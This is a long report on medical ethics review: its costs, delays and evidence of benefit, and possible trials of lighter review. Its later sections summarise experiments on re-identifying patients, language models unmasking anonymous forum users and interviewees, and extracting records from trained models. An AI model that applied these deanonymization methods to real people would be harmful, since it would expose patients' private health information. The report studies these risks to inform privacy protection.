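More recent British accounts give a rough estimate of about £5,700 a project. The Health Research Authority spent £20.7 million on running costs in the year to March 2026, and ethics committees gave opinions on 3,607 new projects. The estimate overstates the cost of ethics review alone, because the money also paid for governance checks, advice on confidential records and more than 6,000 reviews of changes to existing studies. £5,700 would be a trivial expense for a drug company but more than a tenth of the Portuguese team's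 grant of about €50,000.

The estimate also leaves out volunteers' time. Ethics committee members in England gave more than 75,000 unpaid hours in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Performance report 2024-25* (2025). That is about 19 hours for each of the 3,869 studies that committees across the UK decided that year, although members also spend time on changes to existing studies. These accounts also omit researchers' hours. An Australian paper, *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research*, notes that high costs and long delays have affected observational studies as well as clinical trials.

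Silberman and Kahn searched for every study with original data on the costs of American ethics review, found 52, and counted a cost as a burden only if it added nothing to the protection of participants. That definition is sensible, but someone has to judge which of a committee's demands were unnecessary. The best evidence came from committees that received identical study plans and asked for different or even incompatible changes, which can't all have been essential.

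Silberman and Kahn concluded that the burden was real, but that the evidence was too limited for firm conclusions about it except in multi-site research. A US rule now requires single review for many federally funded studies, though *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* argues that it has often shifted the burden instead of reducing it. Committees publish far more data on timing than they did in 2011, but the number of days a review takes doesn't show how much of that time was worthwhile.

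### The COVID-19 fast track

In March 2020 the British health secretary issued a notice directing GP practices to supply the records needed for the COVID-19 response, so researchers didn't have to wait for thousands of practices to agree. *The challenges of replication* (Williams, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked for a research programme that used national records. One ethics committee approved the whole programme, and a board of data holders, researchers and members of the public then checked that each new project fell within that approval.

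Analysts still needed accreditation, their university had to join a data sharing agreement with NHS England, and a separate team inspected results before they left the secure data environment. The main saving came from answering the legal and ethical questions once for many projects.

Williams and colleagues describe the steps but not how long they took, so it is hard to say how much faster access became. For research in general, the Health Research Authority's median time to approve non-commercial studies fell modestly, from 91 days in 2019 to 77 in 2020 and 70 in 2021. But the number of studies it approved, including commercial ones, also fell, from 4,315 to 3,825, which may have left staff with more time for each. The medians also combine urgent COVID-19 studies with other studies.

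A committee can act much faster when it gives a study priority. In June 2026 Oxford researchers applied to test an Ebola vaccine, and a committee reviewed the trial five days later and gave its final opinion after 19 days (Health Research Authority, 2026). The Authority had used the same fast-track scheme for COVID-19 studies. But the scheme is for trials of medicines, and it works partly because few studies use it, so giving every study priority would remove the benefit.

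Ethics review can be slow even when research is urgent. *Operational Research to Support Rapid Evidence-Based Responses to Outbreaks* describes 16 pandemic studies of how to run health services. Their approvals took a median of 77 days, and ethics review was the slowest step, with a median of 50 days. Twelve of the teams used expedited review, but it didn't shorten the wait. Among other things, the teams blamed infrequent meetings and committees' unfamiliarity with this kind of research, neither of which changes when an application is marked urgent.

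The British fast track also limited what researchers could study. The national set of GP records contained only the information officials considered relevant to the pandemic. Williams and colleagues had planned to repeat a study of COVID-19 and mental health, but too many of the diagnoses were missing, so they studied diabetes instead. The emergency notice expired in 2022, and their regional database in Greater Manchester then needed a new approval. That approval covers any health research, so it gave researchers broader permission than they had during the emergency.

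The pandemic provides weak evidence about which checks to keep. The law, the committees' priorities and data holders' effort in preparing records all changed at about the same time, so nobody can attribute the speed to any one of them. A lack of scandals also would not prove that the missing checks were useless.

### AI projects and studies that never started

Very little of this evidence is about AI. None of the committees' figures separates AI projects from other research, and the Health Research Authority wrote in 2026 that it did not yet have a measure of its support for research with new technologies such as AI. The Irish estimate and the Confidentiality Advisory Group's times are probably the closest substitutes, because they cover research using existing records.

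Mount Sinai's 71 days may be especially misleading for an American AI team. A team using de-identified data may not need IRB review, and in that case its project wouldn't be counted in the hospital's averages. Its wait would come from finding a data holder, negotiating a contract and preparing the records, which an IRB's dashboard doesn't measure.

Administrative records also overrepresent projects that finish. The Maputo average of 56 days omits 47 applications that were still pending when the researchers did their analysis, and 40 that went on to a national committee and took an average of 161 days. Projects that teams abandoned before applying don't appear in the records.

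British ethics committees gave opinions on about a quarter fewer studies in 2024 than in 2018. The Health Research Authority attributes this to a shift towards larger studies at many sites and to new rules for student research. Some researchers may also have given up on applying, but their number can't be calculated from a count of opinions.

To find out why projects are abandoned, someone would have to follow them from the first enquiry to a data holder and record why each one went ahead, changed or stopped. The estimated cost of review could rise considerably if good projects were being abandoned while waiting for approval, or fall if most of the abandoned projects were weak or had asked for data they didn't need.

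## What ethics committees find, change and miss

Whether a two-month ethics review is worth the wait depends on what the committee does with the research plan. It may notice that a team is about to share identifiable records too widely, or it may only correct the wording of a leaflet. Researchers have described committees' work in detail but have rarely measured how much harm it prevents.

### What the evaluations measured

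In 2011 Abbott and Grady published a systematic review of studies evaluating American ethics committees. Part of it examined how far committees carry out federal regulations, which measures compliance but is weak evidence of safety. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) reports that Abbott and Grady wanted clearer expectations of what review should achieve, and thought data on the risks participants actually experience would help.

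Nicholls and colleagues searched more widely and found 198 studies, the latest from early 2014. Of these, 147 examined committees' administration and 103 reported members' views. Only seven studied research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees' decisions, but none defined either in a way that other researchers could measure. None was a controlled trial of any part of ethics review.

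In a newer review, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025) examined 38 studies of who sits on committees and what training they receive. They found little evidence about which mix of members makes a committee effective.

Studies of ethics review often measure approval times and paperwork because committees already record them for every application. Harm is harder to measure because it is rare and may happen years later, somewhere the committee doesn't monitor. For example, a committee may never hear that someone lost a laptop containing the patient records.

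The US government has the same problem. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how two agencies oversee about 2,300 boards. The Food and Drug Administration inspected an average of 133 a year. The Office for Human Research Protections, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), averaged seven, less than 1% of those it oversees. Inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations. Neither agency had assessed whether the boards protect research participants, although the HHS inspector general had called for work on performance measures in 1998.

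GAO accepted that such an assessment would be difficult. Nobody has validated a measure of protection, and because an IRB works alongside sponsors, institutions and research staff, it is hard to tell who prevented a particular harm. In the Portuguese vaccine study, for example, the exact dates were removed during negotiations with the data holders, long after the ethics committee had given conditional approval.

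Counts of the studies each board reviews are also unreliable. GAO found 96 organisations that reported the same number of studies for every board they ran. One had added up the studies from its eight boards and entered the total for each board. Calculating a board's injury rate would require an accurate count of the studies it reviewed, even with a complete list of injured participants.

Federal agencies considered a central database of adverse events, which are medical problems that occur during a study, whether or not the study caused them. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that it would measure how well participants were protected. The database would have suited drug trials better than records research, where the typical harm is a loss of privacy.

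In December 2025 HHS was still working on its inspection programme and blamed staff cuts for slow progress. But GAO has closed its recommendation on measuring effectiveness as "implemented" because the agencies had met with experts to discuss the options, although HHS did not adopt a new measure.

In 2009, GAO reported a direct test of committees' judgement. Its undercover investigators had invented a medical device and sent a study plan for it to three independent IRBs, which are boards that don't belong to a research institution. One board approved the plan and later closed. Three boards are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and reviewing a fake device takes different skills from reviewing a request for hospital records. But the method has an advantage over every survey of committees, because the investigators knew the right answer in advance.

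### What committees ask researchers to change

Committees rarely stop a study. In 2015, full British committees refused 5% of applications, approved 24% at once, some with minor conditions, and required revisions to the other 71% (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016, *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*). They eventually approved 99.9% of the revised applications. If committees protect patients, they must therefore do it mostly through the changes they request or the care that researchers take before applying.

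Many of the requested changes concern consent. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues followed 104 reviews by IRBs at 10 large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases. They addressed risk less consistently. In studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it, and half of all reviews did not compare risks with benefits. A board that doesn't discuss risk in a meeting hasn't necessarily neglected it, because a member may have read the safety plan beforehand and found nothing wrong with it. Still, it is odd for boards to attend to the consent form so much more often than they compare risks with benefits.

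Some edits to consent forms are trivial. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports how 35 IRBs responded to two study plans. They requested 65 changes to the consent documents, 23 of them about readability, grammar and similar matters, and only four boards wanted the study plan amended. A readable form does help patients decide whether to join a trial. Other corrections may matter more than they seem to. If the leaflet says that data will stay in the hospital but the study plan says that they will go to a company, correcting the inconsistency means telling patients where their data will actually go.

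Tumilty and colleagues' review suggests that committees focus on consent partly because members from outside science tend to concentrate on the consent form and rely on the scientists' opinions about the rest of the plan. Anyone can judge whether a leaflet is clear without the rare expertise needed to assess a server's security.

Data protection receives less attention, though how much less depends on the study. In *Ethical and coordinative challenges in setting up a national cohort study*, Tilch, Pütz and colleagues (2023) sorted 353 comments that German committees made on a study of COVID-19 patients. Patient information accounted for 53% of the comments, consent forms for 21%, the study plan for 15% and data privacy for 3%. The 3% probably understates the attention to privacy, since they may have counted comments on how the patient leaflet describes data sharing under patient information.

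*Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that a committee in Thailand raised confidentiality in 23% of clinical studies and 41% of non-clinical ones between 2010 and 2013. These are shares of studies, so they can't be compared directly with the German figures, which are shares of comments. The difference between the two Thai figures suggests that committees pay more attention to privacy when a study poses less physical risk, which is encouraging for research on records.

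The evidence on *data minimisation*, which means giving researchers no more data than they need, is mostly single examples. In one of the German comments, the committee asked why the study needed genetic tests as extensive as whole-genome sequencing. Such questions could reduce harm, because data that was never collected can't be stolen. None of these studies measures how often a committee's question led a team to collect less.

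Committees also comment on scientific design, though people disagree about whether they should. Supporters argue that a study that can't answer its question offers no benefit to weigh against its risks. The Thai committee commented on methods in more than 80% of non-clinical studies and more than 90% of clinical ones. It is less clear whether committees do this well. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the guidance of 35 American IRBs for words related to scientific quality. Nearly all the guidance mentioned study design, but only 53% mentioned ways to reduce bias and 10% mentioned controlling for confounders, which are hidden differences between groups that distort a comparison. For example, a drug may look dangerous in hospital records because doctors give it to sicker patients.

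Shum and colleagues focused on clinical trials, where the gap may matter less than it appears because randomisation deals with most confounding. Records-based studies usually have no randomisation, so a board that used the same guidance for them would get little help with confounding, one of their most common flaws. But the team searched documents for keywords and observed no decisions, so a board with a competent statistician may review studies better than its manual suggests.

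### Projects without a consent form

Most medical AI projects that reuse records have no consent form, so the largest category of committee comments hardly applies to them. Studies of the changes committees request are therefore a poor guide to what review adds for these projects. A committee might use the time saved to examine the data more closely, or it might just have fewer comments.

American regulations give it little direction. Some exempt studies need a "limited" review, in which one IRB member checks that there are "adequate provisions" for privacy and confidentiality. As *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* notes, the rules barely explain what counts as adequate. The article suggests that the reviewer might consider:

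- whether someone could re-identify the records;
- who else will receive them;
- how long the team will keep them;
- how the team will secure them, and what would happen to patients if they leaked.

This list suits an AI project better than anything on a consent form, but it covers the data and includes nothing specific to the trained model.

In England, the Confidentiality Advisory Group's March 2025 minutes record questions about data flows and opt-out notices. These questions were more relevant to records research than most of the comments in the German study. The notice to patients partly replaces the consent form, and its wording matters too, because patients can't opt out of a project they haven't heard of. One set of minutes doesn't show how often the group's questions make a project safer.

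### Whether members understand AI

Evidence about committee members' knowledge of AI is weak and mostly old. Tumilty and colleagues published their review in October 2025 but searched the literature in February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Only a minority of the studies they found reported a general shortage of expertise on committees. The gaps appeared in less familiar subjects, including data science and new technologies. Outside experts helped when committees consulted them, but little was known about how often committees did so.

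*Ethical use of big data for healthy communities and a strong nation*, a 2024 article about the US military's health system, warns that most IRBs know more about complying with HIPAA than about cybersecurity or the ethics of large datasets. This is an opinion, not a survey result, but it is plausible given that these boards spent decades reviewing drug trials.

A reviewer who doesn't understand how models learn could mistakenly let a team publish a trained model as freely as a table of averages. The reviewer could also demand a safeguard that doesn't work, such as a promise to remove a patient's data from the model on request, which the team may be unable to keep.

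Members could similarly misjudge the risk of re-identification. Someone who thinks it depends only on names and addresses will be reassured by a dataset without them, even if it contains exact dates for a rare sequence of operations. A member who thinks any record can be traced may reject a low-risk project that uses broad age groups inside a secure data environment. A count of harms would not include the research lost through such a rejection.

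A university may train a model and later license it to a company under a contract that the ethics committee never reads. Even a member who fully understood the deal might doubt that the committee had the authority to consider it. According to the article on military health data, IRBs rarely deal with intellectual property. American rules also discourage them from weighing the long-range effects of research.

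Bringing in an expert would help with many of these problems, but someone has to realise that the committee needs one. A few screening questions could make that clear. Will anyone outside the team receive the model? Has the team tried to extract training records from it? Who will own it? But many American projects on de-identified data never reach a committee, so adding experts to committees can't help with those.

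### Deterrence and the missing comparison

It would be hard to test whether review protects people by reviewing only half of all studies and comparing the number of injuries in each half. The law generally requires review of federally funded research on people, and most leading medical journals require it for publication. Few patients would want to join a risky drug trial that had not been reviewed. For records research, leaks are also so rare that the test could need tens of thousands of projects, as in the earlier example.

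A committee's files also can't show how much difference it makes, because they don't show how researchers would have behaved without it. Suppose that 10 teams in every 100 would ask for patients' names they don't need if nobody checked. In one country, nine of them leave the names out because they expect the committee to object, and the committee refuses the tenth. In another country, all 10 ask for the names and the committee notices only one. Both committees refuse 1% of applications, but the first has kept 10 teams from getting names they didn't need and the second has kept only one.

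Deterrence would be easier to see when the rules change. The revised Common Rule exempted more kinds of American research from full review. If the prospect of review had been restraining researchers, those with newly exempt projects should have started requesting more identifiers, keeping data longer or sharing them more widely. Projects that still needed review should have changed less. The University of Washington's decision to review some AI research on de-identified data allows the reverse test. Smaller data requests after August 2025 would be a sign of deterrence. A fall in the number of projects would be harder to interpret, because review may have stopped good projects as well as careless ones.

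The requirement for ethics review can protect patients even when no review takes place. A team may remove identifiers so that its study qualifies for an exemption, and the committee's files will not record that change.

Critics tend to treat the lack of measured benefit as evidence that ethics review has little benefit. The think tank IFP, which wants researchers to be able to choose their IRB, writes that current practices impose burdens "without clear corresponding gains in participant protection". Defenders reply that nobody has measured the gains properly. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, researchers have studied the burdens of review far more than its benefits.

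Defenders of review are right that the missing evidence doesn't show it to be useless. But the same argument could be used to defend a useless check, so it can't justify any particular check. It is also less convincing for effects that would be easy to observe. For example, researchers could test whether a committee notices an insecure server in a study plan without waiting for a rare data breach.

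### How to test a lighter review

A trial could compare ordinary review with a lighter version, such as one trained reviewer using a privacy checklist, for projects that only read existing records. Every team would submit the same application, and a computer would randomly assign it to one kind of review. An independent panel of patients and privacy, security and clinical experts would then read the original and approved plans without knowing which kind of review the project had received. The panel would count the serious flaws in each plan, and the difference would measure what the review contributed.

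The panel would do this before any data were released, and the team would have to fix any serious flaw the panel found. No patient would depend on the lighter review alone, so the trial would be much easier to justify than one that left projects unreviewed. The panel should also count pointless demands, because otherwise a committee could do well in the trial by objecting to everything.

Using flaws instead of breaches makes the trial much smaller. Suppose that 10% of plans still contain a serious flaw after ordinary review, and the trial is meant to rule out an increase of five percentage points or more under lighter review. With a 95% confidence interval and an 80% chance of success if the two reviews are equally good, the calculation is:

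*projects per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05² ≈ 565*

That is 1,130 projects in total. The Confidentiality Advisory Group reached 130 final outcomes in 2025, and at that rate it would need almost nine years to supply them, so several countries or many hospitals would have to take part. A margin of five percentage points is also generous, since it would allow the share of flawed plans to rise by almost half. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of projects needed.

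The organisers could add fake applications with known flaws, as GAO did, to measure what each kind of review misses. This would also test the panel, which might overlook the same things as the committees. The weakness of the whole approach is that it counts flaws in plans without measuring the harm they cause, so someone would still have to estimate how often an insecure server, for example, leads to a leak.

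Assigning individual projects at random would also miss deterrence, because every team would write its application knowing that it might get the full committee. A *stepped* trial could detect it, because researchers would know which review to expect. Twelve hospitals might start with ordinary review, and every six months three of those still using it, chosen at random, would switch to lighter review after announcing the change. If data requests became more careless after the switch, compared with those at hospitals yet to switch, that would be evidence that full review had been deterring careless requests. This design would need more projects, because applications from the same hospital tend to be similar.

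Dixon-Woods and colleagues have shown that controlled tests of ethics review are practical. In 2013 six English committees gained an "ethics officer", who was supposed to spot problems and discuss them with applicants before the meeting. The team compared these committees with 18 others over the same months in 2012 and 2013. The average decision time fell from 33.3 to 32.0 days with the officers and rose from 32.6 to 32.9 days without them, but this difference could be due to chance. The project counted as service evaluation, so it didn't need ethics review itself.

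Anyone planning a larger trial can learn from the study's difficulties. The committees were not chosen at random, and the team couldn't find a match for one of them because its record of decisions was so unusual. In 31% of cases the officer and the applicant had no contact before the meeting, so many applicants never received the help that the study was testing. A trial of lighter review could fail in the same way if cautious committee staff quietly kept doing full reviews. The organisers would need to record what reviewers actually did, and return a year later to check whether the research teams had kept to their plans.

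## Experiments on re-identifying patients and extracting records from models

Lighter ethics review is easier to defend if de-identified data carry little risk. Researchers have tested that risk by trying to identify the patients in such data and, more recently, by trying to extract patients' records from trained models. The share of people they identified ranges from well under 1% to about two thirds, largely because researchers gave the attacker very different advantages.

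### How a few facts can single out a patient

An attacker can identify a patient even if the record doesn't include a name, by matching facts in the record to the same facts next to a name somewhere else. Researchers call this *linkage*. It works if the record is *unique*, meaning that nobody else's has the same combination of facts.

Suppose a town has 80,000 residents, spread evenly over 80 birth years and four postcode districts, and one in ten of them goes into hospital each year. Someone wants to find a particular neighbour in the hospital's de-identified records. Each extra fact shrinks the group that the neighbour could belong to:

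| Fact added | Residents who still fit |
|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 80,000 |
| Born in 1961 | 1,000 |
| Lives in the northern postcode district | 250 |
| Went into hospital in 2025 | 25 |
| Went in during March | About 3 |
| Went in on 14 March | Probably 1 |

There is about a 94% chance that none of the other 24 patients was admitted on the same day as the neighbour. The exact date is the most identifying detail, and releasing only the year would leave the neighbour among 25 people. The agency that runs Medicare in the US withholds any count of fewer than 11 patients. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of privacy in medical AI, uses the same cut-off to decide when a patient is at risk of re-identification. By that standard, releasing even the month of admission would put the neighbour at risk in this town.

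Some teams, including Du and colleagues, replace dates with the number of days between events. The intervals remain in the data, so someone who knows the dates of a patient's two hospital stays can still count the days between them and look for a record with the same interval.

Rocher and Morley write in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that records are often unique and vulnerable even in incomplete datasets. Data holders are sometimes reassured when a dataset covers only part of the population, because a matching record might belong to someone else. But in the example, probably only one person in the whole town fits all the facts, so if the hospital released a tenth of its records and one of them matched, it would very likely be the neighbour's.

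### Tables, scans and genomes

The American computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made linkage famous around 2000 by using public records to find the governor of Massachusetts in a medical dataset without names. Sweeney also estimated that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of sex, date of birth and postal code. This figure does not measure how many people have actually been identified. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit this work with shaping the safe harbor rules.

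Sweeney later used details printed in newspaper stories about 81 named patients to match 35 of them (43%) to records in Washington State's hospital discharge data. The rate would be lower for people whose illness or accident had not made the news.

In March 2026 The Guardian tried to re-identify a volunteer in data from UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers. Researchers had accidentally put a file online with hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a volunteer gave a reporter their month and year of birth and details of a major operation, and the reporter found the volunteer's diagnoses. A single attempt is too few to estimate a success rate, but many colleagues and relatives would know those two facts.

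The newest evidence on brain scans is expert opinion. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Jwa, 2026), experts rated 34 types of imaging data, from research scans to summary tables. They judged that 38% to 67% of the types could be shared with minimal restrictions if other safeguards were in place. The study did not test these ratings by trying to identify anyone from a scan.

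A genome is harder to anonymize than a birth date. It stays the same for life and partly matches the genomes of relatives, so a cousin's entry in a family-history database can help identify a patient. But the attacker needs a second source of DNA with names attached, which most people who know a patient don't have. UK Biobank has never let researchers download whole genome sequences, but its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) attributes this to the size of the files.

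### Clinical notes

Doctors' and nurses' notes are riskier than tables because identifying details can appear anywhere in the text. These details are usually removed by software, some of which works badly. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which one trained tool caught only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while tools that look names up in a dictionary caught 97%. A hospital that relied on the first tool before releasing those notes would have left most of the names visible to any reader.

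Jiang and colleagues tested how much identifying information remains in patient notes after a standard de-identification tool has processed them. They trained a language model on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital, to guess six facts: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and local income level, and the month and year of the note. The model guessed the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time.

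They measured the borough guesses by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.83 on the original notes and 0.78 on the de-identified ones, so removing the identifiers took away little of the information about where patients lived. Even guesses based on the diagnosis alone scored 0.59.

The team then searched a list of the hospital's patients for those who matched the guesses and picked one at random. At best, this had a 0.34% chance of naming the right person, about 37 times the 0.0091% chance from simply guessing the most common answers. The attacker had big advantages: a complete patient list and thousands of notes from the same hospital with the answers attached. But a real attacker could use details that the random pick ignored, such as an unusual hobby.

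Jiang and colleagues calculate that a 0.34% risk would expose more than 800,000 people in American cities. An attacker would need notes on every city resident and a list to match the notes against, so the figure works better as an illustration than as a forecast.

An earlier experiment had a much higher success rate. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, matched 9% of redacted notes to the right heart failure patient in a database of several thousand, after the best of three tools had masked everything it recognised as identifying. Here too the attacking model had trained on the hospital's own notes. The team chose notes that had contained many identifying details, because their first attempts with ordinary notes had worked poorly. That choice makes sense for a stress test of redaction software, but 9% is not the risk for a typical note. The smaller pool of candidates probably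 also raised the success rate.

### Language models as investigators

Jiang's and Morris's teams had to train special models, but general-purpose language models can now search the web and reason about what they find, work that used to take a human investigator hours. The main tests so far have used forum posts and interviews rather than health records.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave large language models descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and links removed. The models correctly identified 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names they offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The same approach matched 9 of 33 scientists to partly redacted interviews about their work, although the team had to check those matches by hand and couldn't be certain of them.

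The forum users were easy to identify. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles, which let the team check its guesses. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who take care to stay anonymous leave fewer clues, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar in harder cases even if the success rate isn't.

For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best systems each identified the person behind 47% to 48% of them. Masking the names of people, places and organisations was a weak defence. In a sample of interviews that models had identified, at least one model still succeeded in 85.3% of cases after masking. But when Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). Some correct matches may have gone unverified,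 but the gap suggests that choosing people with a large public presence can raise a test's identification rate considerably.

These systems' stated confidence is also a fairly good indicator of whether they are right. When the six strongest configurations expressed high confidence, 89% to 97% of their answers were correct. This makes them more dangerous than an attack like Jiang and colleagues', in which the attacker can't tell the rare correct name from hundreds of wrong ones.

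A clinical note that mentions a patient's job, town and children contains the same sort of clues as an interview. The model still has to find those clues online, and most people don't publish their medical history. A patient who has blogged about a rare cancer is therefore much easier to re-identify than one with the same cancer and no blog. A dataset of diagnosis codes offers less to search for than a note. Even so, the expert's certificate behind Du and colleagues' dataset predates all of these tools.

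### How a trained model can hold records

A model learns by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. It usually learns general patterns, but if a passage appears many times, or the model is large compared with its data, those numbers can store the passage almost word for word. This is called *memorisation*, and researchers usually define it as the ability to extract training data from the model. According to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), researchers have not yet agreed on what memorisation means for models trained on coded health records.

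*Membership inference* is a more limited attack, in which someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This can be harmful by itself. If a model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, knowing that someone was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

Signs that a model has memorized patient records are easy to confuse with ordinary medical knowledge. A model given "type 2 diabetes" may correctly predict a metformin prescription for a patient who was not in its training data, because doctors prescribe metformin to many people with diabetes. Researchers therefore compare the model's results for patients in the training data with its results for similar patients who were not. Only the difference between the two groups is evidence of memorization.

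In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tested for memorisation in a model trained on the coded, de-identified records of 228,508 hospital patients. They gave the model part of a patient's history and had it generate what came next. It was at most 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for patients in its training data than for other patients. A difference that small would barely help an attacker work out whether a particular patient was in the data.

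They then tested whether the model would reveal depression to an attacker who knew just enough of each patient's early history to distinguish it from every other history in the training data. For 300 training patients with depression, 16.4% of the model's continuations included the diagnosis, compared with 16.8% for 300 patients with depression who were not in the training data, so the model was predicting the diagnosis from common patterns. The short prompts may have made the test too easy to pass, since many patients' depression appeared much later in their records.

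In another test, the team trained a second model after attaching a random label, A or B, to each patient's record. Medical knowledge does not help predict a random label, so the model could beat chance only by memorising the labels. It scored an AUROC of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others, which shows weak memorisation. When the team deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, the model recovered their labels almost perfectly, so the test can detect strong memorisation.

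Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, got a much more worrying result from written notes. They trained a language model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small American family practices, and left the names in. Stanford University's IRB approved the study with a consent waiver, and the notes stayed in a secure system. The team then gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and checked whether the note it wrote revealed a sensitive diagnosis. For patients in the training data, the AUROC scores were:

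| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| All of that and the patient's name | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| All of that and some of the patient's medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The last row lists roughly the facts in an appointment reminder, so a member of the patient's household might know them. With those facts, scores for patients in the training data were higher than for similar patients outside it, by 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. With only the facts in the first row, the average difference across six diagnoses was zero.

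Those scores cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which was about a third of them for abortion and HIV. About half of the test patients had the condition, whereas only 0.9% of the patients in the training data had HIV. An attacker who tried this on everyone would probably see more false alarms than the team did.

Counting copied text would have exaggerated the danger, because a phrase that thousands of patients share doesn't identify any of them. When the model was given the appointment details, 95.9% of the notes it wrote contained a passage copied word for word from the patient's real notes. But 36% of the copied text was standard wording such as "Negative for chest pain", and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. Repetition within one patient's notes is riskier, because doctors often paste an old history into a new note, which gives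 the model more chances to memorise it.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show what caused the leak. Ronaghi and colleagues' model was about 180 times larger, read free text instead of codes, and saw patients' names. They warn that their result shows such leaks can happen but doesn't measure how common they are, and that de-identifying the notes first might reduce the risk. They also didn't test the extra training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, which could make leaks less or more likely.

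UK Biobank's oversight committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on its participants' data to reproduce that data. Stibbe and colleagues' result suggests that this is not inevitable, but Ronaghi and colleagues' result suggests that it would be unwise to assume a model is safe without testing it. A committee deciding whether a team may publish its model could ask for this kind of comparison between patients whose records were used in training and other patients.

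### Synthetic records

Synthetic records describe patients who don't exist. A model learns the patterns in real records and generates new ones with similar patterns, which researchers may be able to share with fewer restrictions. Yan, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Benchmark Health Data Using a Tabular Diffusion Transformer*, recommend synthetic records for testing medical AI without exposing patients, but say that the records' privacy still needs careful evaluation. A generator that has memorised a real patient's record can reproduce it among the synthetic ones.

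One common test measures how close each synthetic record is to the nearest real record in the generator's training data, and compares this with the distance to real records left out of training. If the synthetic records are much closer to the training records, the generator has probably been copying. Other tests check whether an attacker could tell that a patient's record was in the training data (membership inference), or use the synthetic data to guess a real patient's missing diagnosis.

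Averages can obscure risks to the patients who most need protection. Suppose that 9,990 of 10,000 synthetic records are harmless blends and the other ten are near copies of the records of people with rare diseases. Those ten would barely change the average distance. Stibbe and colleagues make the same point about privacy scores in general.

Their depression experiment in effect tested synthetic data, since the model wrote artificial histories. These histories revealed no more about training patients than about anyone else. But the overtrained model shows what could happen with a small dataset. A hospital with 1,000 patients with a rare disease has good reason to want synthetic records, and it also has to be especially careful that the generator doesn't reproduce the real ones.

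### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits in advance how much any result can depend on one person. The data holder adds random noise so that, for any possible result,

*chance of the result with your record ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without it*

and the same holds with the two swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including a patient's record can change the chance of any result by at most about 10%. At ε = 1, the chance can rise to 2.7 times what it was. Unlike removing names, this works whatever else the attacker knows, including facts that appear online years later.

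Differential privacy makes answers less accurate. For a simple count of patients, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 patients at ε = 0.1. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 5,000 patients with diabetes, but it makes a count of 12 patients with a rare disease close to useless. Answering more questions also weakens the protection, since ten separate answers at ε = 0.1 together guarantee only ε = 1.

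The training software limits how much each patient can change an AI model and adds noise to every adjustment. This discourages memorisation but also makes it harder for the model to learn from unusual patients. The model may therefore lose the most accuracy on people with rare conditions, who are also the easiest to re-identify. The loss depends on the dataset size and the chosen ε, so a team has to measure it for its own model, both overall and for small groups of patients.

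### Why so few cases come to light

In March 2026 UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that after 14 years there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". Rocher and Morley think such statements play down the risk. They point out that the UK privacy regulator treats records as personal data if someone could re-identify them using public sources and ordinary detective work, whether or not anyone has.

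Malicious cases are probably rare. For a criminal, stealing named medical records from a hospital is easier than working out names one at a time. Approved researchers would risk their careers for little gain. Former partners, journalists and others interested in one particular patient probably have the strongest motive. They may already know the dates and operations that make linkage easy, but most can't get the data unless it leaks.

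The experiments tend to overstate the risk for a typical patient because researchers need to know the right answers. Unmasking people who want to remain anonymous would be unethical, so Lermen and colleagues chose people who had already identified themselves. Hospital teams work with their own patients, whose names they already have, so they can train their models on better data than an outsider would get.

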